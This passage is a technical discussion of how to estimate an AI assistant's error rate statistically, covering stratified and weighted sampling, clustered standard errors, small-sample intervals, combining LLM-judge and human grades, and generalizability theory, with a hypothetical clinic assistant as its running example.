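With 1,000 messages and an error rate of 3.16%, the standard error is 0.55 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so an observed rate of 3.16% gives an interval of about 2.1% to 4.2%. If an evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

### Adding up the strata

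Suppose she instead samples each type of message separately. Let W_h be the share of messages in stratum h, p_h the assistant's error rate there, and n_h the number of prompts she tests. The domain error rate is the sum of W_h × p_h over the strata, and she estimates it by replacing each p_h with the rate she observes, written p̂_h:

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

Random sampling within a stratum makes each p̂_h correct on average, so the weighted sum is correct on average too. The samples are independent, so their variances (squared standard errors) add up. Multiplying a rate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h², which gives:

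SE(p̂) = √[Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h]

For example, she might test 250 messages of each type and find 81 errors.

| Type of message | Share (W_h) | Errors in 250 prompts | Observed rate (p̂_h) | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 60% | 3 | 1.2% | 0.72% |
| Medication | 25% | 9 | 3.6% | 0.90% |
| Symptoms | 12% | 22 | 8.8% | 1.06% |
| Possible emergencies | 3% | 47 | 18.8% | 0.56% |
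| Total | 100% | 81 | | 3.24% |

Her estimate is 3.24%. She doesn't know the true p_h, so she puts the observed rates into the formula and gets a standard error of 0.56 percentage points and an interval of 2.2% to 4.3%. More than half of the variance comes from administration, where she found only three errors, because the formula squares its 60% share.

This standard error treats the shares as known. If emergencies really made up 5% of messages and administration 58%, the domain error rate would be 3.54% instead of 3.16%, and testing more prompts would not reveal that the weights were wrong.

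### Unequal chances of selection

Sometimes the chance of selection varies from message to message in a way that four strata can't describe. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general solution in 1952. Let π_i be the chance that message i enters the sample, and let y_i be 1 if the assistant gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. For a log of N messages, the *Horvitz–Thompson estimate* adds up the following over the sampled messages:

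p̂ = (1/N) Σ y_i/π_i

An error with a 1-in-24 chance of selection counts as 24 errors if it enters the sample and as none if it doesn't, so on average it correctly counts once.

In a log of 10,000 messages, the evaluator's 250 administration prompts are sampled from 6,000 administration messages, so each has a weight of 24. The weights for the other types are 10, 4.8 and 1.2. Multiplying her error count for each type by its weight gives an estimated 72 + 90 + 105.6 + 56.4 = 324 errors in the log, or 3.24%. The stratified estimate is a special case of this weighted estimate.

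The general formula is more useful when she samples patients. In the earlier example, a hundred patients sent 40 messages each and a thousand sent six each. If she draws half of the patients and then one random message from each, a message from a frequent sender has a 1-in-80 chance of being selected and any other message has a 1-in-12 chance. If she weights the frequent senders' messages by 80 and the others by 12, her estimate centres on 3.16% per message, instead of 2.57% without weights.

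But this correction makes the estimate less precise, because only about 50 of her 550 prompts come from frequent senders, and those 50 represent 4,000 messages. Her standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.75 if she had drawn 550 messages directly from the log. She should therefore sample messages if she wants a per-message rate.

The lecture notes *Stratified Sampling*, like many textbooks, also multiply each stratum's variance by 1 − n_h/N_h, where N_h is the number of messages in the stratum, because a larger sample leaves less of the stratum unseen. The evaluator tested 250 of the log's 300 emergencies, so the factor is only one sixth. She should use it to estimate how the assistant handles last quarter's emergencies, but leave it out when forecasting next quarter's, because even all 300 are only a sample of what patients might send.

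#### Reweighting after sampling

An evaluator who draws a simple random sample can also apply weights afterwards. Suppose her 1,000 messages happen to include 590 about administration, 245 about medication, 125 about symptoms and 40 possible emergencies. At the assistant's usual error rates, she would find about 34 errors, or 3.4%, partly because she drew ten more emergencies than their share of the log would predict. Multiplying each type's observed error rate by its true share and adding the results brings the expected estimate back to 3.16%.

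Survey statisticians call this *poststratification*. It gives nearly the same precision as fixing the proportions in advance, if each stratum has enough prompts. She needs to get each stratum's true share from a source other than the sample, such as a count of the whole log. She should also choose the strata before looking at the results, so that she can't try several groupings and keep the one with the lowest error rate.

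### How to divide 1,000 prompts

An evaluator who knows the shares can divide her prompts among the strata however she likes and still get an unbiased estimate. The division affects only its precision. Zuev (2013), in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, derives the best division for an overall average, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934:

n_h = n × W_hσ_h / Σ W_jσ_j

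Here σ_h is the standard deviation within stratum h, which for right-or-wrong answers is √[p_h(1 − p_h)]. A stratum gets more prompts if it is large or if its results vary a lot. These are the results for the clinic:

| Design | Administration | Medication | Symptoms | Emergencies | Standard error, whole domain | Standard error, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 600 | About 250 | About 120 | About 30 | 0.55 points | About 7.3 points |
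| Proportional | 600 | 250 | 120 | 30 | 0.54 | 7.3 |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.54 | 2.5 |
| Neyman | 390 | 320 | 212 | 78 | 0.48 | 4.5 |

Proportional allocation barely improves the overall estimate. Zuev shows that it removes only the variance between strata, Σ W_h(p_h − p)², divided by the number of prompts. At the clinic, that is less than 5% of the total variance, even though error rates range from 1% to 20% across message types, because nearly all of the variation is between right and wrong answers to messages of the same type. Neyman's allocation helps more, and an evaluator would need about 1,300 simple random prompts to match it.

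The designs differ much more in how precisely they estimate the error rate for emergencies. With 30 emergency prompts, the evaluator can say only that the assistant gets roughly 6% to 34% of emergencies wrong. With 250, she can narrow this to 15% to 25%, and her overall estimate is as precise as before. If the clinics care about emergencies in particular, the equal set is probably the best of the four, although its 250 administration prompts give a less precise estimate for that type than 600 would.

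In a different population, equal numbers can make the overall estimate much less precise. Kalton, Brick and Lê measure this loss of precision in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys. They use the *design effect*, the statistician Leslie Kish's term for the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

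In one example, a country has 80% of its people in one region and 20% in the other. If a survey takes 1,000 households from each region, the design effect for the national average is 1.36, so the 2,000 households estimate that average as precisely as a simple random sample of 1,471.

Their formula assumes that the regions have equal averages and equal variances. Applied to the clinic's equal set, it gives a design effect of 1.75, or an effective sample of only 571. The true design effect is 0.94, because the equal set over-represents the types whose results vary most. Kalton and colleagues warn against using the formula without checking these assumptions, and here it would have led the evaluator to reject a good design.

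Neyman's allocation depends on the error rates that the evaluator is trying to measure, which is a weakness. If she guessed that the assistant got only 0.1% of administration messages wrong, she would give them 169 prompts instead of 390, and her standard error would be 0.56 points, slightly worse than with no strata. Zuev adds that a survey with several questions usually has no allocation that is best for all of them. An evaluator who wants separate rates for wrong advice and for rudeness has the same problem. A cautious choice is to give each stratum a number of prompts between its proportional share and the number she thinks is best.

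### Prompts that share a source

So far every prompt has counted as a separate piece of evidence. This overstates the amount of evidence if the evaluator writes 100 templates and makes ten variants of each, for instance by changing the patient's age or the name of the medicine. Each template's variants form a cluster.

With clusters of m prompts, and a correlation of r between the results of two prompts in the same cluster, the design effect is:

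1 + (m − 1)r

This follows from the variance of a cluster's total number of errors. Each of the m prompts contributes σ², and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts contributes rσ² because their results are correlated. The total is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r], compared with mσ² if the results were independent.

If errors on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.3, ten variants per template give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 prompts from 100 templates are then equivalent to about 270 independent prompts, and the standard error of a 3.16% error rate rises from 0.55 to 1.06 percentage points. Generating more variants soon stops helping. With 50 per template, the 5,000 prompts are equivalent to about 318 independent ones, and the limit for 100 templates is about 333, however many variants each has.

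Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences into AI evaluation. The method doesn't require equal clusters or a known correlation. For n questions with scores s and an average score of s̄, it adds a term to the ordinary variance:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If both scores in a pair are above average, or both are below, the product is positive and the standard error grows.

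Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the design effect that the two standard errors imply.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
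|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information. The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem, so the 0.3 in the clinic example is realistic for prompts that differ only on the surface.

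Not every group is a cluster in this sense. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to adjust standard errors should depend on how researchers drew the sample, not on whether the adjustment changes the result. They recommend adjusting when the sample includes only some of the groups in the population. In one of their simulations, which drew units at random from all 100 groups in the population, the clustered standard error was 0.100, while the correct one was 0.004.

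By this rule, the clinic's evaluator should cluster by template, because her 100 templates represent many others that are not in the test, and treat the four message types as strata, because the test includes every type.

Whether she should cluster by patient depends on which error rate she wants to estimate. If she draws single messages at random from last quarter's log and wants the error rate for that log, she can ignore that some messages share a sender. If she wants to forecast next quarter's rate, she should cluster by patient, because other patients will write then and those in the log are only a sample. She can do this if she kept the codes that link each patient's messages.

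### Intervals for small samples

The usual interval relies on the *central limit theorem*, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this works for small benchmarks by simulating thousands of evaluations with known accuracies and counting how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also performed poorly.

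The usual interval can also give unreasonable results. For three errors in 250 administration prompts, it runs from −0.1% to 2.5%, which includes impossible negative error rates. If the evaluator had found no errors, the interval would have had zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a simple error rate. The first is the *Wilson interval*, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

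[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The second is Bayesian. It starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. After k errors in n prompts, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. Standard statistical software calculates both.

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
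|---|---|---|
| 3 errors in 250 administration prompts | −0.1% to 2.5% | 0.4% to 3.5% |
| 6 errors in 30 emergencies | 5.7% to 34.3% | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| 32 errors in 1,000 random messages | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

The Bayesian interval for the emergencies is 9.6% to 37.5%, almost the same as Wilson's. The choice of interval matters little for a simple random sample of 1,000 messages, but an evaluator who reports each stratum separately will often have small samples even if the whole set is large.

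Both methods give an interval for one stratum at a time. For the weighted total, she could draw a plausible error rate for each type from its Beta distribution, multiply each rate by that type's share, add the results, and repeat this several thousand times. But the starting distribution then noticeably affects the answer. With the 81 errors found earlier, these totals would average 3.6% instead of 3.24%, mainly because a uniform starting distribution makes an administration error rate of 50% as likely as one of 1%. A starting distribution that favours low rates would reduce the shift, but she would have to justify it.

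Small samples are even harder to handle when the questions are clustered. In the simulations, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions. Of the methods Bowyer and colleagues compared, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every sample size. An evaluator with a dozen templates should use such a model or, better, write more templates.

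### Uncertainty about the questions and about the answers

Language models generate text partly at random, so an assistant may answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on another. A score can therefore vary with both the prompts sampled and the answers generated for them. The right standard error depends on which of these sources of variation the evaluator wants to include.

Suppose the assistant always fails on 2% of the clinic's messages and fails one time in ten on another 11.6%. Its domain error rate is still 3.16%. The evaluator has 1,000 random messages and can run each one several times.

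| Answers per message | Standard error for these 1,000 messages | Standard error for the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 points | 0.55 points |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.45 |

With enough runs, she can learn the error rate on her messages exactly. But she would still have only 1,000 messages, and a different 1,000 might have included more that the assistant always gets wrong. Miller advises averaging the scores of the repeated answers to each question, then calculating the standard error across questions. Treating five answers to each of 1,000 messages as 5,000 independent results would repeat the clustering mistake.

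Miller also advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it can change the error rate itself, so the clinic's evaluator should test at the temperature that will be used with patients.

In AI 800-3, NIST bases its analysis on this difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages).

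According to NIST's summary, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of questions. The simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions on a fixed benchmark don't change. Some pairs of models therefore differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy.

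Keller and colleagues also used *generalized linear mixed models*, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model j has an ability a_j and each question i has a difficulty d_i, and the chance p_ij of a correct answer follows:

log[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)] = a_j − d_i

The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates them from all 22 models' answers together. When the assumptions fit the data, it gives about the same accuracy as a plain average but a narrower interval. The estimates can also help find faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so evaluators who rely on experts to label prompts as easy or hard should check the labels against results.

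The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their results varied more between questions. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from adding questions on the table task, while repeated answers would be relatively more useful on the logic task.

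Generalized accuracy still refers only to questions similar to the benchmark's, and those may not resemble the questions in the deployment domain. Miller likewise imagines that the questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. GPQA-Diamond is not a random sample of what scientists ask chatbots, so even a perfect interval for generalized accuracy isn't an interval for accuracy on scientists' requests. A mixed model fitted to the nurse's overly clear emergency messages would narrow the interval around 12.8%, although the true rate is 20%.

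#### Comparing two assistants

When two systems answer the same questions, the variation between questions partly cancels out of the difference in their error rates. The clinic's assistant has a domain error rate of 3.16%, and its rival's is 3.76%. If the evaluator tests each on a separate random sample of 1,000 messages, the standard error of the difference is 0.82 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.60-point difference.

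If both assistants answer the same 1,000 messages and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.58 points. Miller recommends this *paired* comparison because the same questions tend to be hard for different systems. The evaluator would still need about 3,600 shared messages for a difference of 0.60 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, or about 7,100 messages per assistant if the samples were separate.

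### Combining human and automatic grades

These sample sizes are a problem if nurses have to grade every answer. A language model can grade 10,000 answers cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Suppose the clinic's automatic judge flags 80% of the assistant's wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones. It will flag about 4.5% of all answers, which overstates the 3.16% error rate by more than a third.

The evaluator can use nurses' grades on a random 500 of those answers to correct the total. Write h̄ for the share that the nurses mark wrong, j̄ for the share of the same 500 that the judge flags, and J̄ for the share it flags among all 10,000:

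p̂ = h̄ + b(J̄ − j̄)

If the judge happens to flag a smaller share of the 500 than of the full set, the 500 probably also contain a smaller share of errors, so the formula raises the estimate. The number b sets the size of this adjustment, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With b = 1, the evaluator takes the share of the full set that the judge flags and subtracts the judge's average mistake on the 500, which is the basic form of *prediction-powered inference*. She can also estimate the best b from the data.

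She could instead use the judge's verdicts as strata. She would sample some flagged and some unflagged answers, have the nurses grade them, and weight the two error rates by 4.5% and 95.5%. All these methods are correct on average if she fixes b and the numbers in advance, but they differ in precision.

| How the evaluator uses the judge, with 500 nurse-graded answers | Standard error |
|---|---|
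| Not at all | 0.78 points |
| Correction with b = 1 | 0.72 |
| Correction with the best b (0.56) | 0.60 |
| Strata, with 22 flagged and 478 unflagged answers (proportional) | 0.60 |
| Strata, with 111 flagged and 389 unflagged (Neyman) | 0.46 |
| Strata, with 400 flagged and 100 unflagged | 0.79 |

The best correction and the proportional strata are equally precise because they use the same information. Having the nurses review more flagged answers improves the estimate a lot, but only up to a point. If they review 400 flagged answers, they see so few unflagged ones that the estimate is worse than it would be without the judge, because all the errors the judge missed are among the unflagged answers.

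Liu, Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in real data in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (October 2026). They used three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. Every item already had a human label. They hid the labels, revealed a quarter of them under different procedures, and measured how close each estimate came to the result from the full set.

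Most of the gain came from sampling. The researchers sorted the items into ten bins by automatic score, sampled each in proportion, and took the weighted average of the human labels. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and more than twice as high for most of the question-answering systems. After binning, even the best possible linear correction, which they calculated from the hidden labels, reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

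Unequal allocation, which gave more labels to bins where the automatic scores suggested more variation, was riskier. It reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, in one case by 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for another. For that system, the automatic grader scored the answers in the top bin as almost certain to be supported by their evidence, so the bin's quota fell from 25 labels to five. People had found support for only 77% of those answers. The clinic's evaluator would run the same risk if she trusted her judge whenever it found no error.

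A pilot round of human labels can show where the judge is unreliable. For 17 of the 19 systems, allocating labels based partly on a pilot worked better than allocating them from the automatic scores alone. But the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the system. The pilot results influence how many more labels each bin gets, and the ordinary formulas don't account for this.

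More accurate estimates for individual systems also didn't guarantee a better choice among them. With 250 labels per system, the score-based allocation was more accurate than proportional sampling for most of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within five to ten score bins and a weighted average of the human labels. This is sensible advice for the clinic's evaluator, though the number of bins calls for some caution. With 500 labels, she would expect only about 16 errors in all, so if she used ten bins, several might contain none. The results also concern fixed sets of answers, so they show how to estimate what human graders would have said about those answers.

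Another approach is to estimate the judge's own error rates and work backwards. If the judge flags a share t of wrong answers and a share f of correct ones, the share it flags overall is tp + f(1 − p), and solving for the error rate gives:

p = (share flagged − f)/(t − f)

For the clinic, this is (4.46% − 2%)/(80% − 2%), or 3.16%. But the result is very sensitive to f when errors are rare. If the nurses' 500 grades happened to show the judge flagging 1% of correct answers instead of 2%, the estimate would rise to 4.4%.

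*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by estimating all three rates together from the human and automatic grades. The method keeps t and f within ranges that are plausible given the human-labelled answers, which adds a small bias but reduces random variation. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't use strata. A version with strata based on the judge's confidence had up to about 30% less error than the strongest competitor, and the largest gains came when human labels were scarce.

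## When the prompts are not a random sample

The formulas for a domain error rate assume that the evaluator drew her prompts at random. Most evaluators instead write their prompts, generate them with a language model, or use whatever conversations people have agreed to share. Psychologists face the same problem, because they write their own test questions and then analyse the scores as if they had sampled the questions from a much larger set. They have argued for decades about what statistics can contribute when the questions aren't a random sample.

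In *Person and Population as Psychometric Concepts* (1965), Jane Loevinger objected to describing test questions as a sample from a population. In her view, the members of a population can in principle be catalogued. A census can do that for people, but nobody has a catalogue of all possible test questions, or a rule that would generate one, so there is no population of questions to sample from.

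McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the idea of a domain of items but concedes much of this. A tester can write only nine questions about the keys of Beethoven's symphonies. Even in a larger domain, McDonald suspects that people write their best items first, and that later items fit the domain less clearly and start to fall into subgroups. If so, a nurse who expands a set of invented emergencies from 100 to 500 isn't enlarging the same sample.

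The objection applies to the messages a nurse might have written and, in a weaker form, to next quarter's messages, which nobody has sent yet. It doesn't apply to a random draw from last quarter's log, because the log is an existing list of messages.

### Cornfield and Tukey's bridge

The standard reply to the objection that the prompts are not a random sample appears in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (Cornfield and Tukey, 1956). It describes a geneticist who experiments on one race of fruit fly. Statistics can support a conclusion about that race, but the geneticist usually wants to say something about all fruit flies, or even all insects, and has to rely on biology for the rest. Cornfield and Tukey compare this to crossing a river by way of an island, where statistics is the bridge to the island and knowledge of the subject is the bridge from there to the far bank.

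The clinic's evaluator has 500 prompts and wants to know the assistant's error rate on next quarter's patient messages. If nurses wrote the prompts, the standard error measures how precisely she has estimated the error rate on, roughly, the emergency messages that these nurses would write if asked again. To estimate the error rate on patients' messages, she also needs evidence about how they differ from the nurses'.

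Cornfield and Tukey add that it can be better to sample from a population closer to the one of interest, even if the estimate becomes less precise. In the example of the nurse who wrote too many clear emergencies, the expected error rate on her prompts was 12.8% instead of 20%. With 1,000 such prompts, the standard error is only 1.1 percentage points, but the bias leaves the estimate typically off by about 7.3 points. Thirty real emergencies drawn at random would give an equally accurate estimate, with no bias and a standard error of 7.3 points. A hundred would reduce the standard error to 4 points.

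A commenter on *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (Jessica, 2024), a blog post about this passage, doubts that the first span is ever purely statistical. This seems right for prompt sets, because the evaluator has already used her knowledge of clinics to decide what counts as an error and which messages to group together. The commenter also worries that people who get the first span right will feel free to ignore the second.

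Michael Kane's *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982) shows why the second span matters. Kane defines an attribute as an average over a universe of observations. A test is valid to the extent that it estimates this average accurately, and reliable to the extent that repeated estimates agree. Standardising a test can improve its reliability but damage its validity. If the clinic network trains all its nurses to write emergencies to one pattern, their sets will agree closely on about 12.8%, but that figure will be wrong for the patients.

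An evaluator who accepts Kane's model still can't list every message in the universe, but she can say which messages belong to it. Anyone who doubts that her prompts represent the universe can collect other messages that belong to it and check whether the error rate changes. Loevinger is still right about the margin of error, which describes only how the result would vary if someone could repeat a draw that never took place.

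### Treating the test items as the whole language

Herbert Clark found the same gap in research on language. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), he criticised experimenters who tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Their significance tests accounted for variation between people but not between words.

Suppose an engineer at the clinic network writes 20 refill requests and 20 billing questions and runs each one 100 times. The assistant's true error rate is 3.6% for both kinds of message, but the rate varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With only 20 messages of each kind, the error rates of the two sets will typically differ by about 4.5 points by chance. If the engineer considers only the variation between runs, he will calculate a standard error of about 0.4 points and conclude that the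 assistant is clearly worse at one kind. A colleague who wrote 40 other messages could conclude the opposite.

Clark recommended treating the words as a sample too, so that the standard error includes the variation among them, and choosing them by a proper sampling procedure. Miller applies the first recommendation to AI benchmarks by advising researchers to calculate standard errors across questions.

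Tal Yarkoni extended the argument in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) from words to everything an experimenter holds constant, including the task, the instructions and the laboratory. One of his examples is a finding that witnesses who describe a robber's face become worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment, all with the same video of a robbery. With so many participants, they could estimate the effect precisely for that video, but they learned almost nothing about the effect for other robbers. Yarkoni wants researchers either to vary such conditions and include them in the statistical model, or to make narrower claims.

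A claim about only the tested prompts is sometimes enough, for instance when an engineer checks an update on a fixed set of messages. But an evaluator who reports an error rate for patients is generalizing beyond the prompts she tested, so she needs to know how much the result depends on each choice she could have made differently.

### Dividing the variance among its sources

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, is a method for measuring this. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain it with a test that could have used other questions, other examiners or another day. The questions, examiners and days are sources of variation, each called a *facet*. The *universe score* is the average over all the combinations of these that the decision maker would accept as equally good. For the clinic's evaluator, that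 is the error rate over all acceptable messages, wordings, graders and runs.

She first runs a *generalizability study*, varying each facet to estimate how much variance it contributes. She then uses the results to design a *decision study*, the test she will rely on.

Shavelson and Webb illustrate this with a study in which two interviewers separately questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. The interviewers' inconsistency from one survivor to the next contributed 1.82, the raters' contributed 0.27, and 1.58 remained unexplained. Real differences would account for 33% of the relevant variance in scores with one interviewer and one rater, compared with 56% with two of each.

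By the same figures, with four ratings per survivor, using four interviewers and one rater would raise the share to 62%. Using one interviewer and four raters would give only 45%, so it would be a waste to hire more raters.

#### More items or more wordings

Suppose the clinic's evaluator scores each answer 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Her generalizability study finds a variance of 0.02 between items (the underlying questions), 0.01 between wordings of the same item, and 0.005 for the remainder, which includes graders and repeated runs. With n items and w wordings of each, one run and one grade per prompt, the standard error is:

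SE = √[0.02/n + 0.01/(nw) + 0.005/(nw)]

She can use 200 prompts. With 200 items in one wording each, the standard error is √(0.035/200), or 0.013. With 100 items in two wordings each, it is √(0.02/100 + 0.015/200), or 0.017. New items are better because each one also adds a new wording, while a second wording of an old item does not reduce the error that comes from differences between items.

This can reverse when rewording an item is much faster than writing a new one. If a nurse needs 20 minutes to write an item with its grading rules but two minutes to reword it, the time needed for 200 items is also enough for about 182 items in two wordings each. The standard error would be slightly lower, at 0.012.

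The formula also assumes that the wordings of different items are unrelated. If one nurse writes all the items, their wordings share a style. Suppose style accounts for a tenth of the wording variance, which is 0.001. Error rates then differ between styles with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

| How she uses 200 prompts | Standard error if wordings are unrelated | Standard error if styles matter |
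|---|---|---|
| 200 items, all in one style | 0.013 | 0.034 |
| 100 items, each in two styles | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 200 items, half in each of two styles | 0.013 | 0.026 |

With 2,000 items in one style, the standard error would still be 0.032. A second writer is therefore worth finding before the set grows past 200 items.

#### What nobody varied

An evaluator who used only one style can't discover this problem from her scores, because they don't show what scores another style would have produced. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the same limit for graders. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability statistic was 0.522 for its marks and 0.523 for the correct marks. The statistic depended mainly on how varied the answers were. To learn about the grader,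 an evaluator has to compare its marks with correct ones, or vary the grader or its instructions.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, did vary the grader, using 350,000 judgments by nine language models of answers from several dozen AI systems. If a judge favours some systems over others, more items only measure its preferences more precisely. With one judge and unlimited items, the share of relevant variance that reflects real differences between systems approaches this limit:

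σ²(systems) / [σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × judges)]

Here σ²(systems × judges) is the variance from judges' differing preferences among systems. For questions from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the limit was 0.60 across all nine judges and 0.80 across the six current ones. The limit was 0.99 when judges compared pairs of answers, but they favoured whichever system's answer was shown first by 8.6 percentage points.

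These limits apply to comparisons between systems. An error rate estimated with a single judge has additional uncertainty from how strict that judge is overall, as with L2-Bench's graders.

Repeated runs can also fail to vary. At first, Anand's software returned a stored copy of the earlier response for 99.8% of repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. An evaluator who sees no variation between runs should check for stored responses before concluding that the judges are consistent.

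Generalizability theory has two weaknesses. Shavelson and Webb call the estimates of variance its Achilles heel, because they are unstable in small studies. With only two writing styles, the estimate of the variance between them depends on a single difference, and its standard error would be roughly 1.4 times as large as the variance. The theory also assumes that the conditions in the study are a random sample of all the acceptable ones, which is the assumption Loevinger attacked. It strengthens the inference from the sampled prompts to similar ones and widens the range of prompts that inference covers, but prompts in two nurses' styles are still not written the way patients write.

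### How much close variants matter

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how consistently models answer close variants of simple questions. They built 136 families of four prompts. In one family, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Within a family, the names, layout or other details change, and sometimes the answer does too, but the task should be equally hard. The researchers tested 18 models, running each prompt six times without tools.

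The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for those five models fell to 86%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored about 19%. The top models got at least one of the 16 answers right in every family, so they could do every kind of task in the set, but not every time.

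The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models' errors were instead concentrated in particular families, so an evaluator should treat each family as a cluster, as Kelly and colleagues did when they calculated their intervals.

Neither figure is an error rate for everyday use. The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four runs, and they applied a similar rule with seven models to the variants. When they had more variants than they needed, they usually dropped the easiest. Failures are therefore more common than in a random set of simple questions. The 86% combines repeated runs with changed prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from wording.

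The result still matters for a set with one wording per item. The clinic's assistant may answer "Can I take ibuprofen with this?" correctly and fail when a patient names a different painkiller. The effect of wording on the score averages out over many items if the evaluator chose each wording at random from those that patients use, but not if she chose the clearest one each time.

### What a large convenience sample is worth

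Some prompt sets consist of real requests in large numbers, but only from people who agreed to share them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of such a sample. Let f be the share of all requests that the sample includes, σ the standard deviation of the outcome across all requests, and ρ the correlation between being in the sample and failing. Then:

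sample error rate − true error rate = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ

To derive the formula, let R be 1 for requests in the sample and 0 for all others, and let Y be 1 for failures and 0 for successes. The sample's error rate exceeds the true one by the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and Y. The standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)], so dividing by f gives the formula. The formula requires no assumptions about how requests ended up in the sample.

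Suppose a large clinic chain receives 1,000,000 requests and the senders of 100,000 agree to share them. The true error rate is 3.16%, and the correlation between opting in and failing is −0.01. The square root is 3 and σ is 0.175, so the sample's error rate is too low by 0.01 × 3 × 0.175, or about 0.52 percentage points, and the evaluator would observe 2.64%.

To find the size of a random sample with the same typical error, she can set its variance, σ²/n, equal to the square of this error. The σ² cancels, which leaves:

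n ≈ f / [(1 − f)ρ²] = 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 1,100

The 100,000 requests estimate the rate about as accurately as 1,100 random ones would. But the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.05 points, which makes the estimate look very precise even though it is about ten standard errors from the true rate.

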